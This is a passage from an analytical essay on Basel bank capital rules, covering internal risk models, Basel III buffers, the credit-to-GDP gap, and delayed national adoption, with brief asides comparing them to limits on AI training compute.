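| Step, for a loan of 100 | PD of 0.25% | PD of 1% |
|---|---|---|
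| Default rate in the bad year | 6.4% | 14.0% |
| Loss in the bad year | 2.89 | 6.31 |
| Loss beyond the expected loss | 2.77 | 5.86 |
| Maturity adjustment | × 1.43 | × 1.26 |
| Required capital | 3.96 | 7.39 |
| Equivalent risk weight | 49.5% | 92.3% |

The last row agrees with the illustrative weights in an annex to the Basel Committee's 2004 text. Under the 1988 rule, the loan needed capital of 8 in either case. Under the 2004 text, a bank with exactly 8 reports a ratio of 16.2% with the lower estimate and 8.7% with the higher one.

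A bank could arrive at either estimate honestly. In a grade with 400 borrowers, a default probability of 0.25% means one default a year on average, and 1% means four. But if the true figure is 1% and borrowers default independently, the bank will see no more than one default in about one year out of eleven. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so a bank whose records cover only good years can easily arrive at the lower figure. The estimate of loss given default matters just as much, because the required capital is proportional to it.

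The change from the old weights was larger for home loans. The Committee's table gives a mortgage with a default probability of 0.5% and a loss given default of 25% a weight of 19.5%, compared with 50% under the 1988 rule. Capital on a mortgage of 100 drops from 4 to 1.56.

The formula takes no account of what else the bank owns. The Committee thought a model of each bank's whole portfolio would be too complex for most banks and supervisors, so it calibrated the formula to a well-diversified bank and left supervisors to deal with less diversified banks under the second pillar.

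### One loan, several answers

American supervisors tested the method on 26 banks from late 2004, in the fourth impact study. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), required capital fell by 15.5% in total and by 26% at the median bank. Requirements rose for some types of lending and fell for others, and the banks disagreed widely on the risk weights.

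| Type of lending | Change in required capital | Average risk weight, middle half of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Credit lines secured on homes | −74.3% | 9.2% to 33.6% |
| Other home mortgages | −61.4% | 8.4% to 24.0% |
| Companies, banks and governments | −21.9% | 21.3% to 54.2% |
| Credit cards | +66.0% | 76.9% to 132.0% |

Some of this spread was legitimate, since one bank may have safer customers than another. To see how much, the supervisors asked a group of the banks for their estimates on identical loans, which were large corporate credits that several banks shared. The resulting requirements still varied significantly, and some banks' were consistently lower than others'. The results were similar when banks estimated the risk of a mortgage with a specified credit score, loan-to-value ratio and age. The supervisors concluded that differences in data and method explained more of the spread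 than differences in the loans themselves.

The study was a trial run, and the fall in the total is weaker evidence than the spread. Banks took part on a best-efforts basis with unfinished systems, and nobody checked the figures they submitted. 2004 was also a good year for borrowers, and only a handful of banks allowed for lower recoveries in a recession. Other errors raised the total, and the supervisors could not say whether it was too low or too high overall. But part of the spread came from choices that the framework allowed, such as which years of data to use, and better systems would not have removed that part.

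The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, told Congress that the reductions were "excessive". More than a third of the cuts for single loan types at single banks were between 50% and almost 100%. Investment Executive's *More analysis needed on Basel II bank agencies say* reported that the American agencies had postponed their draft rule. In September 2005 the agencies announced a longer timetable and said that banks would still have to meet the existing leverage ratio, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores risk weights. The FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, argued before the Senate in November for keeping that ratio, and the FDIC testified that month that all the agencies found the study's results unacceptable.

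The United States planned to apply only the advanced version, and to require it only for what FDIC (2005) staff called the "largest, most complex institutions". The final rule appeared in December 2007, and no American bank completed the compulsory trial period before 2014. Elsewhere, required capital was expected to fall by less. A fifth study, covering the G10, estimated an average fall of 6.8% for large international banks, according to Investment Executive.

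By 2013 banks in other countries had used the method for several years, so the Committee could compare their results. It asked 32 large banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies. They mostly ranked the borrowers in the same order but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences could move the reported ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, a quarter of the 8% minimum, although most banks were closer to the middle. In a separate comparison of actual balance sheets, the Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in average weights to real differences in the banks' assets. It later put a floor under the models' results.

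### Northern Rock's dividend

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank with assets of more than £100 billion. On 29 June 2007 its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), approved its use of Basel II models. In its half-year results on 25 July, the bank said that "the benefits of Basle II" enabled it to raise its interim dividend by 30% (quoted in the blog post *Northern Rock interesting angle*, 2007). It also planned to pay out a larger share of its earnings and to buy back shares.

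In mid-September the bank had to ask the Bank of England for emergency funding, and depositors queued outside its branches in Britain's first bank run since Victorian times. David Llewellyn writes in *The Failure of Northern Rock* (Bruni and Llewellyn, 2009) that they withdrew about £3 billion in three days, 11% of the bank's retail deposits. The £60 million dividend was still due in October. Property Week reported that members of parliament called on the bank to abandon it, and the bank soon did.

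The amounts involved don't support blaming the models for Northern Rock's failure. The 30% dividend increase came to about £14 million, which would have made no difference to a bank that lost deposits at a rate of £1 billion a day. Northern Rock raised over 70% of its funding in wholesale markets, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* (2007), and those markets stopped lending. The *Fifth Report* of Parliament's Treasury Committee held the directors mainly responsible for a "reckless business model" that relied too heavily on this funding, and found that the FSA had failed in its duty. The episode does show how quickly a bank can treat a lower calculated requirement as money for its shareholders. Northern Rock announced the increase 26 days after the approval, when its shares had lost almost a third of their value in the year.

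### Tarullo's criticism and the banks' influence

Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who joined the board of the Federal Reserve in 2009, made the most thorough case against the method in *Banking on Basel* (2008). He doubted that credit models were reliable enough to set legal minimums, or that supervisors could check them. He also objected that Basel II, as an international agreement, made it hard for members to check one another's compliance, which bears more directly on regulator networks. Under the 1988 rule, a foreign supervisor could roughly work out a bank's requirement from its assets, but Basel II made the requirement depend on thousands of internal estimates that only the bank and its home supervisor had seen. A lenient supervisor could approve low estimates without breaking any rule. Tarullo preferred simpler common requirements, including a minimum ratio of capital to unweighted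 assets.

The Institute of International Finance, an association of large international banks, pressed the Committee during the 1990s to recognise banks' own models. Ranjit Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, attributes much of the outcome to these banks' early and privileged access to the Committee. Kevin Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, agrees that they had this access but finds their influence mixed, because the Committee rejected many of their requests.

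The successive drafts fit Young's account better. Until the third draft, banks would have had to hold capital against expected losses as well as unexpected ones. Banks objected, and the Committee dropped the requirement. This was a concession, but the argument for it was sound, since banks already cover expected losses through provisions and still had to show that those provisions were adequate. The Committee also planned to multiply the formula's results by 1.06 so that total capital would not fall, which banks are unlikely to have wanted. Banks seem to have influenced the choice of method more than the level of capital.

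### The defence of Basel II

Defenders answer that the fixed weights had already failed. Securitisation had made the 1988 ratio misleading at the largest banks, and Northern Rock can also be used to support their case. Marco Onado, a contributor to the volume by Bruni and Llewellyn, argues that the bank's business model took the arbitrage opportunities of Basel I to their limit. Northern Rock had grown by around 20% a year for a decade under the old weights and had operated under the new ones for less than three months.

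Defenders of Basel II also point to the dates. The Basel Committee set a transitional floor that tied each bank's requirement to the 1988 rule. For banks on the foundation version, the requirement could fall by no more than 5% in 2007. The advanced version became available only at the end of that year, with a maximum fall of 10% in 2008. The crisis began in the summer of 2007, so Basel II cannot have caused the thin capital with which most banks entered it. The defence is convincing on this point but weaker on the method itself, because the spread in the American study and the 2013 results did not depend on the crisis. A transitional floor also doesn't stop a bank from planning its dividends around the lower requirements to come.

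Even with more accurate models, capital requirements based on current estimates of risk would fall in good years and rise in recessions, when capital is hardest to raise. The Federal Reserve reported analysis suggesting that requirements for some types of loan swing by 20% or more over a business cycle. Charles Goodhart argued in the Northern Rock volume that risk-sensitive rules, together with accounting at market prices, were making the financial system's booms and busts worse.

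The Basel Committee acknowledged that banks have an incentive to minimise their capital. Any firm that calculates its own legal requirement has a similar incentive, and the harm depends largely on how soon someone else can prove that its figure is too low. Daily losses showed when a bank's trading model had produced too low a figure, and a penalty followed. Low figures for loans were not exposed until the next recession, after the bank had paid out capital it turned out to need.

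Training compute is more like the first case. Measuring it requires no forecast of rare events, so an inspector with the developer's records could recalculate it as soon as a run ended. Developers would still dispute which operations count. Because a limit has to apply before a run is complete, the regulator would also need to see the developer's plans and monitor the run.

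## Basel III: how the standard was tightened after the 2008 crisis

In the autumn of 2008, governments in Europe and the United States rescued large banks, many of which had been reporting sound capital ratios. The Basel Committee responded with *Basel III* (2010), a standard that attributes the depth of the crisis largely to debt. Banks in many countries had borrowed too much, on and off their balance sheets, while the amount and quality of their capital declined. Many also had too few assets they could sell quickly when lenders withdrew.

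### A larger committee and a faster one

The leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies, called on the bodies that write financial standards to review their membership. In March 2009 the Basel Committee (2009) invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, South Korea, Mexico and Russia to join. In June the Basel Committee (2009) invited the five remaining G20 countries, along with Hong Kong and Singapore. The two rounds raised the number of member jurisdictions from 13 to 27. The chairman, Nout Wellink, told Investment Executive that the newcomers would improve the "global reach and acceptance" of the standards. Many countries had adopted the 1988 ratio without any say in it, and the largest of them could now help set the standards.

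The Basel Committee decides by consensus and had doubled in size, but it finished Basel III faster than Basel II, which had taken five years. The members published their proposals in December 2009 and the final text on 16 December 2010, according to Mondaq's *Basel III the nearly full picture*. The governors and heads of supervision settled the framework in July and September 2010, and the G20 leaders endorsed it in Seoul in November, as the Basel Committee (2010) reported. The BIS explained the hurry in *Financial regulatory reform*, a chapter written the following year, which warned that "memories tend to be short" and that the work had to be done while people still felt its urgency.

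Banks got much longer to comply.

| On 1 January | Minimum common equity | With the conservation buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2014 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 5.125% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 5.75% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 6.375% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 7.0% |

The Committee said it delayed the full requirement so that banks could build up capital from profits and share sales while they kept lending. For example, a bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 and common equity of 4 that retains 0.4 a year needs seven and a half years to reach 7%. The delay probably also helped win members' consent, since a member whose banks were far below 7% had less reason to block a requirement that would not apply in full for eight years.

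### What each part was for

The Committee kept the minimum for total capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets but changed what had to be in it. Common equity, meaning ordinary shares and retained profits, had to equal at least 4.5% of those assets, and the tier 1 minimum rose from 4% to 6%. In the crisis, losses had come out of common equity, while some of the other instruments in tier 1 had absorbed none as long as the bank stayed open. The table lists the main parts of the 2010 standard and of the package that completed it in 2017.

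| Part | Requirement | Weakness it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Common-equity minimum | 4.5% of risk-weighted assets | Capital that did not absorb losses |
| Conservation buffer | A further 2.5%, with limits on payouts below that level | Dividends and bonuses paid as losses mounted |
| Countercyclical buffer | 0 to 2.5%, set country by country | Large losses after credit booms |
| Leverage ratio | Tier 1 capital of 3% of total exposures, without risk weights | Heavy borrowing behind sound risk-based ratios |
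| Surcharge for the largest banks | 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets | Failures that spread to other banks |
| Liquidity ratios | Liquid assets for 30 days of stress, and stable funding over a year | Reliance on short-term funding |
| Output floor (2017) | Risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of the figure under standard weights | Low and inconsistent results from banks' own models |

A bank whose common equity falls below 7% is using its conservation buffer. Unlike a bank below the minimum, it can continue to operate normally, but it must retain a share of its profits that grows as its ratio falls: 40% at 6.5%, 80% at 5.5%, and everything from 5.125% down to the minimum. A bank at 5.5% can therefore spend only 20% of its profits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses, unless it raises new capital to cover anything more. Early in the crisis, many banks had kept making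 these payments because each feared that a cut would look like weakness, and a cut made under a common rule is less likely to be seen that way.

The Committee adopted a leverage ratio, the kind of requirement that American supervisors had insisted on keeping. For example, a bank might have assets of 100, all of them mortgages, and its models might give them an average risk weight of 15%. Its risk-weighted assets are then 15, so the tier 1 minimum and the conservation buffer together require capital of 1.3. The leverage ratio requires capital of 3, however low a risk weight the models give the mortgages. The 2017 package raised this requirement for the largest banks by half of their risk-based surcharge, so a bank with a surcharge of 2% needs a leverage ratio of 4%.

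The Committee dealt with the models themselves last, in *Finalising Basel III* (2017), which called the variation in risk-weighted assets unacceptably wide. It withdrew the advanced method for loans to banks and to companies with revenues above €500 million, and set minimums for the default probabilities that banks could enter elsewhere. The output floor then limits how much capital banks can still save by using their models. Suppose a bank's whole book consists of company loans of 100 with a standard weight of 100%, and its models give them a weight of 49.5%, as in the earlier example with a default probability of 0.25%. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets from 49.5 to 72.5, and its required capital from 3.96 to 5.80. With the higher estimate of 1% the bank would need 7.39, so the lower estimate still saves capital, but less than half as much as it would without the floor.

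Members found the level of the floor harder to agree on than anything in the 2010 text. Disagreement over it delayed the package for a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*, and late changes made the result milder than many had expected. The floor was to start at 50% in 2022 and reach 72.5% in 2027, but the Committee later delayed the start by a year. The crisis had sped up only the reforms that members could settle while it was recent. They agreed on the floor 13 years after American supervisors began the trial that exposed the problem, and national authorities still had to adopt it.

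### A buffer that rises with credit

The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that a national authority can require when credit is growing unusually fast. It is the part of banking regulation closest to a shared number that regulators adjust over time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) states that the buffer's main purpose is to let banks absorb losses after a boom without cutting off credit. The Committee counts it as a side benefit if the extra capital also makes lending more expensive and slows the boom.

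Every authority first divides total credit to households and non-financial companies, including bonds and loans from abroad, by annual economic output (GDP). The total includes lending from outside the banking system because banks can suffer from a boom that others financed. The authority then estimates the ratio's long-term trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a statistical tool that draws a smooth line through past values and gives more weight to recent ones. The trend for each quarter uses only figures up to that quarter. The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points.

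The guide for the buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets from a gap of 10 points upwards. In between it rises in a straight line:

guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

With a gap of 6 points, the buffer is 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 100, all from lending in that country, would need another 1.25 of common equity. The Committee calculated Britain's gap for the years before the crisis, and the last column shows the buffer the formula gives for those figures.

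| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, second | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

An authority announces an increase up to 12 months in advance, so that banks have time to find the capital. Had Britain followed the guide, the full 2.5% would have come into force in the third quarter of 2007, the quarter in which depositors queued outside Northern Rock. That is just in time. (The British figures also include later revisions to the data, so officials in 2006 would have seen slightly different ones.)

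Reductions take effect immediately, but an authority cannot leave them to the formula, as the last row shows. Early in 2009 British banks needed their capital to absorb losses, but the guide remained at its maximum because credit had not yet fallen and GDP was shrinking, so the credit-to-GDP gap was still widening. The Committee therefore told authorities to look at market signals and bank losses when deciding on a release, and to indicate how long it would last.

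Authorities also have discretion over increases. They must calculate and publish the guide, but they may set a higher or lower rate and explain why. The Committee recommended that they review the rate at least quarterly. A bank that falls short of the buffer faces the same limits on payouts as one that has used up part of its conservation buffer.

A national buffer rate would achieve little if foreign banks could ignore it, since they would take over the lending that domestic banks gave up. Members therefore agreed on reciprocity, which obliges each member to apply another member's rate to its own banks' lending in that member's country. Suppose a bank has 60% of its private lending, measured by the capital it requires, in its home country, where the rate is zero, 30% in a country with a rate of 2%, and 10% in a country with a rate of 1%. Its buffer is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.7%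 of all its risk-weighted assets. The host country sets its own rate, and the home supervisor enforces it on the whole bank. The home supervisor may demand more than the host's rate but should not demand less. A country can set a rate above 2.5%, but other members don't have to apply the excess. No country gives up any legal power, and the BIS publishes all the rates so that banks can calculate their buffers.

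### How well the credit gap predicts crises

Before choosing the credit gap, the Committee's researchers compared it with other possible signals. Share and property prices rose before crises but fell back too early, which would have released the buffer before banks needed it. Bank profits were a reliable signal in some countries but not in most. The credit gap performed best. In the year before nine very severe crises, from Norway's in 1990 to Ireland's in 2008, it averaged 17 points and was always above 2.

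That record looks better than it is, because the Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 after looking at these same crises. The gap also failed to signal several banking crises. In the year before the crises that began in 2007 and 2008, it was about −11 in Germany, −6 in Japan and 1 in Switzerland. The Committee attributes these crises to international exposures, which a measure of domestic credit cannot capture. Reciprocity would have helped a little. The American gap was above 11, so if the buffer had been in place, a German bank would have had to hold the full 2.5% against its lending in the United States, but nothing against its lending at home.

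Other warnings were not followed by a crisis. Australia's gap averaged 17 points in 2007, and its banks survived. Spain's gap was 42 points that year, and the list of crises the Committee used in 2010 included none in Spain after 1993. But in 2012 the Spanish government needed European money to rescue its savings banks. Spain's crisis is perhaps the best evidence for the gap, because nobody had fitted the thresholds to it.

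Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina made the best-known objection in 2011. They showed that in many countries the gap tends to move in the opposite direction to economic growth, because GDP is the denominator of the ratio. An authority that followed the guide mechanically might raise requirements in a recession and lower them in a boom, making the cycle worse. Another problem is that a long boom raises the trend against which credit is measured. In Britain, the trend rose by 28 points between mid-2004 and mid-2009 as the filter took in data from the boom. Had credit then dropped straight back to its level of the third quarter of 2006, the gap would have been about −9 instead of 10. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, an IMF paper on EU countries, adds that the gap is not always the best guide to how much capital banks need for their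 loan losses.

Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the BIS replied to the critics in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (2014). They accepted many of the points, including some about measurement, but argued that critics often mistook the buffer's purpose, which is to protect banks, not to smooth the economy. They maintained that the gap had performed well as a single indicator across many countries and crises. The Committee had already admitted in 2010 that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times" and asked authorities to use judgement alongside it. This answers Repullo and Saurina's objection to using the guide mechanically. But because an authority can depart from the formula's result by explaining why, the formula constrains authorities much less than it appears to.

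### How authorities have used the buffer

The EU wrote the Committee's guidance into law in a 2013 directive, as the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system, noted the following year. The European Central Bank (ECB) describes the method as "guided discretion". The Bank of England soon relied more on discretion than on the guide, raising its countercyclical capital buffer rate to 1% in 2018 although Britain's credit gap was then well below zero.

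When the Covid-19 pandemic closed much of the economy in March 2020, the Bank of England cut its countercyclical capital buffer rate to zero with immediate effect. Sweden's supervisor cut its rate from 2.5% to zero that month. The Federal Reserve had never raised the US rate above zero, so it had no buffer to release. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* reports that temporary reductions in capital requirements supported lending during the pandemic, but calls the evidence "not very conclusive", partly because governments were supporting companies and households at the same time.

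The pandemic exposed a flaw in the original design of the countercyclical capital buffer. In 2010 the Committee expected the buffer to be zero in normal times and to rise only in a credit boom. But a shock can arrive without a boom, and authorities that have waited for one then have no buffer to release. The Basel Committee (2024) reported that a growing number of authorities have since adopted a positive neutral rate, which they keep above zero when risks are neither subdued nor elevated. By July 2023 the Bank of England had raised its buffer to 2%, the level it chose for ordinary conditions. According to MLex's *Countercyclical capital buffers are useful tool for stability, Basel Committee says* (2024), authorities with such buffers have found them helpful in crises that began outside finance. The Committee says it "supports and sees benefits in" these rates, but it has left them voluntary.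 Some countries remain unconvinced, and the ECB and the ESRB set out both sides' views in a joint report described in Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB and ESRB joint report on experiences of using the CCyB early* (2025).

Authorities could make this change quickly because the 2010 text let them set the rate, so they did not have to renegotiate the formula. Reciprocity continued to apply. The disadvantage is that two countries with the same credit gap can now have rates two percentage points apart. A network that wanted one growth factor for everybody could not allow such a difference.

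### Whether banks became safer

According to the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022), average common equity capital at the banks it tracks rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% in 2021, and the leverage ratio rose from about 3.5% to about 6.5%. Banks achieved most of the improvement by adding capital and only a small part by cutting assets.

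To find out how much of this the standard had caused, the Committee's researchers used data on 377 banks from 26 jurisdictions, mostly for the years up to 2019. They reasoned that new rules press hardest on banks with low ratios, so those banks should improve fastest once their own government proposes the rules. This happened for common equity. A bank that started one percentage point lower gained 0.18 points more than its peers over the next five years. The same test showed no such catching up for the leverage ratio.

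Even the result for common equity is not conclusive. An unusually low ratio tends to move back towards the average anyway, and the data begin in 2011, after the Committee had published the standard. The economy was also calm for most of the period. The members were assessing their own work, although they published the unfavourable results.

In 2016, Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers, economists then at Harvard, examined measures such as the volatility of large banks' shares and the cost of insuring their debt. They found little sign that investors considered the banks much safer than before the crisis, and suggested that a fall in the value of the banks' future profits had offset their higher capital. The Committee's own evaluation, which used later data and different measures, reported that market-based indicators of risk had improved. A good capital ratio also does not guarantee a bank's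 survival. Credit Suisse reported a common equity ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, but by March 2023 customers had withdrawn so much money that the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS.

*The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), by the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, argues that the ratios were far too low from the start. It proposes equity of 20% to 30% of total assets, without risk weights. A bank at the Basel III minimum of 3% becomes insolvent if its assets lose just over 3% of their value. Banks object that equity is expensive and that a higher requirement would force them to lend less. Admati and Hellwig answer that shareholders demand high returns largely because banks borrow so much, and would accept less from a safer bank. Debt is cheap for banks partly because interest is tax-deductible and creditors expect a rescue, both at taxpayers' expense.

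The Committee's evaluation gives this argument some support. As banks' capital rose, their costs of equity and debt fell, especially at banks that had started with the lowest capital ratios. Total lending grew in most countries, and there was only some evidence that the weakest banks lent less than their peers. These findings suggest that the banks exaggerated in their warnings about the 2010 standard. But capital ratios rose by only a few percentage points from a low base, during years of very low interest rates, so the findings can't be used to estimate what a requirement of 20% would cost.

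## From Basel to national law: adoption, delay and peer review

In December 2017 the Basel Committee's members agreed that from January 2022 they would apply the package that completed Basel III. When the pandemic began, they postponed the date to January 2023. Australia, Canada and Japan applied most of the package in 2023 and 2024, and the EU followed in 2025. Britain plans to start in 2027. At the start of December 2026 the United States still had no final rule.

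### The United States: two proposals in nine years

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can write capital rules without a vote in Congress. They still took more than five years to publish a first proposal, on 27 July 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) presented the proposal as both the last part of Basel III and a response to that March's bank failures. Silicon Valley Bank had failed after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, a loss it did not have to deduct from its capital. The agencies therefore proposed to cover every bank with assets of at least $100 billion, although the Basel standard is meant for internationally active banks. They also added 20 percentage points to the Basel risk weights for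 home loans and 10 to those for other retail loans.

The agencies expected the affected banks' common-equity requirements to rise by 16% in total, with a three-year transition, according to the National Law Review. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by four votes to two and the FDIC's by three to two (RegReport, *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30*, 2023). Banks campaigned against it, including with television advertisements during football games. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a milder version that would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 9% instead of 19%, but the agencies never published it. Barr stepped down as vice chair early in 2025, after the change of president, and was succeeded by Michelle Bowman, who had voted against his proposal.

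On 19 March 2026 the agencies rescinded the 2023 proposal and issued a new one. This time the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one, with Barr dissenting, and the FDIC's board was unanimous, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). In a memo to the Federal Reserve's board, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) estimated how the new proposal and two other changes that the Federal Reserve wanted to make would together affect the largest banks.

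| Change | Effect on the largest banks' common-equity requirement |
|---|---|
| Remaining parts of Basel III | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for the most important banks | −3.8% |
| New stress tests | −2.4% |
| Total | −4.8% |

The Basel part would raise capital slightly. The reduction comes from easing requirements that the United States sets for itself: a surcharge calculated more strictly than the Committee's, and a buffer based on how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. Because Basel standards are minimums, a member can adopt one in full and still lower its banks' total capital by cutting its additional requirements, and the other members would have no grounds for complaint.

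The estimated effects also vary widely around the average. Only nine banking groups fall under the Basel part, and the estimated changes in their requirements have a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Compared with the current standard weights, risk-weighted assets would rise by 30.9% for trading and fall by 18.3% for lending to companies.

*Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, lists the new departures from Basel. The agencies dropped the extra percentage points on home and retail loans. Some of the remaining departures are stricter than the standard, such as the lack of a lower weight for small and medium-sized companies, and others are looser. For example, a bank could apply the 65% weight for sound companies to unlisted firms that it rates as sound under its own system, whereas the 2023 proposal had reserved that weight for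 certain listed firms. The agencies also dropped minimum discounts on collateral in securities lending, which no other major jurisdiction had introduced. Banks' own credit models had caused the Committee much trouble, and the agencies went further than the Committee by proposing to abolish them as a basis for capital requirements.

Comments closed on 18 June 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Bowman told a committee of the House of Representatives on 1 December that she expected the board to vote on the final rule before the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Banks were still asking for changes, but they and their lawyers no longer expected big ones (Portfolio.hu, *Lazít a Fed*, 2026). One request concerns credit lines that a bank can cancel at any moment, such as the unused part of a credit card limit.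 Banks currently need no capital for these lines, but the proposal would treat 10% of the unused amount as a loan. Banks say they would offer less credit as a result. Regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis, and the 364-day credit lines of the 1990s raised much the same doubt.

Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor* reported that Bowman herself called the rules long overdue, more than ten years after agreement on the core standards. The figure of more than ten years is right for the trading-book rules, which the Committee first finalised in January 2016, but the rest of the package was nine years old that week. The agencies had not proposed a starting date in March, so even after a December vote there would be a further wait before the rules took effect.

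### Europe and Britain wait for Washington

The European Commission proposed its version in October 2021, and the EU adopted it as a regulation on 31 May 2024. Most of it has applied since 1 January 2025. The output floor began at 50% and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with relief until the end of 2032 for some home loans and for loans to companies without an agency rating. The Commission estimated in 2021 that minimum capital requirements would rise by between 6.4% and 8.4% by 2030. The Bank of England, which published its final rules in January 2026, expects an increase of less than 1% for Britain's main banks.

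The trading-book rules, which set capital for securities and derivatives that banks hold for trading, have moved several times.

| Decision | Change of starting date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| EU, July 2024 | Trading book from 2025 to 2026 | No final rule in the United States |
| Britain, January 2025 | Whole package from 2026 to 2027 | Time for American plans to become clearer |
| EU, June 2025 | Trading book from 2026 to 2027 | American and British rules not yet in force |
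| Britain, July 2025 (proposed) | Banks' own trading models from 2027 to 2028 | Uncertainty about other countries' rules |

The EU's regulation already allowed the Commission to postpone the trading-book rules by up to two years, or to soften them temporarily, if other countries' rules differed significantly. After delaying them for the full two years, the Commission consulted in November 2025 on a temporary multiplier that would cancel most of the resulting increase in capital requirements for three years from 2027. In February 2025, Canada's supervisor froze the output floor at 67.5% until further notice because other countries' timetables were so uncertain.

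The EU postponed only this part, which suggests that it was worried about foreign competition. Home loans are mostly a local business, so a French bank loses few of them to an American rival with a lower requirement, but in bond and derivatives trading the two compete for the same clients every day. In May 2025 the governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee unanimously repeated that they expected members to apply Basel III in full and as soon as possible. The Commission announced its second postponement a month later.

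### How long each standard took

The table compares this package with its predecessors. "Law" here means the date the EU adopted its legislation or the American agencies issued a final rule, which is earlier than the date banks had to comply. For the 2017 package, the first proposal is the Committee's December 2014 paper on a capital floor.

| Standard | First proposal | Agreed text | Years to agree | EU law, years after text | US rule, years after text |
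|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | December 1987 | July 1988 | 0.6 | 1.4 (December 1989) | 0.5 (January 1989) |
| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 | 5.1 | 2.0 (June 2006) | 3.4 (December 2007) |
| Basel III, 2010 text | December 2009 | December 2010 | 1.0 | 2.5 (June 2013) | 2.5 (July 2013) |
| Basel III, 2017 package | December 2014 | December 2017 | 3.0 | 6.5 (May 2024) | None after 9.0 (December 2026) |

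The figure for Basel I makes the Committee look faster than it was, because members had discussed capital for several years before they had a proposal. Otherwise, the Committee has moved faster when the need was more urgent. National adoption of the latest package has taken far longer than adoption of any earlier one. The pandemic accounts for about a year of the delay. The package is also longer and more technical than the 1988 text, and it reached national authorities a decade after the crisis that prompted it.

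The EU needed the consent of a parliament and a council of national ministers, yet it finished well before the American agencies, which only had to agree among themselves. Legislatures therefore don't seem to be the main obstacle. The American agencies lacked a stable majority, and a regulator network that relied on its members' rule-making powers to save time would face the same risk whenever an election changed who ran the agencies. Delays this long would be much more damaging for a limit on training compute, which grows severalfold every year.

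### Grading one another's rules

Until 2012 the Committee had no systematic way to find out whether members' rules matched what they had agreed. That year it began the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, a form of peer review in which experts from other members assess one member's rules and the Committee publishes a grade. A senior official from another member leads the team, with support from the Committee's secretariat. The member first answers a long questionnaire about its rules. The assessors then compare the rules with the Basel text, clause by clause, and visit the authorities and some of the banks. Where they find a difference, they ask the authorities for data on how much it changes the ratios of the country's internationally active banks. Other officials review the draft report before it goes to the full Committee. The published version includes the member's reply.

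| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The rules meet all minimum provisions, with no material differences |
| Largely compliant | Only minor provisions are missing, with limited effect on stability or fair competition |
| Materially non-compliant | Key provisions are missing, or differences could have a material effect |
| Non-compliant | The member has not adopted the standard, or differences could have a severe effect |

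The assessors grade each member on each part of the standard and overall. They judge the rules as written, not how strictly the supervisor applies them, so a lenient supervisor would pass if its rules fully matched the standard.

In December 2014 the Committee published its findings on the two largest jurisdictions. It graded the United States largely compliant overall, but materially non-compliant on securitisation and on the standard method for market risk. The securitisation problem arose because Congress had forbidden federal agencies in 2010 to rely on credit ratings in their rules, while the Basel text relied on them heavily. The assessors treated the EU's nine Committee members together and graded the EU materially non-compliant overall, although 12 of the 14 parts of its rules were compliant or largely compliant. Its treatment of banks' own credit models was materially non-compliant,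 partly because the EU cut the capital required for loans to small firms by about a quarter. The part on derivatives was non-compliant. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, but the EU had exempted trades with governments, pension funds and most non-financial companies.

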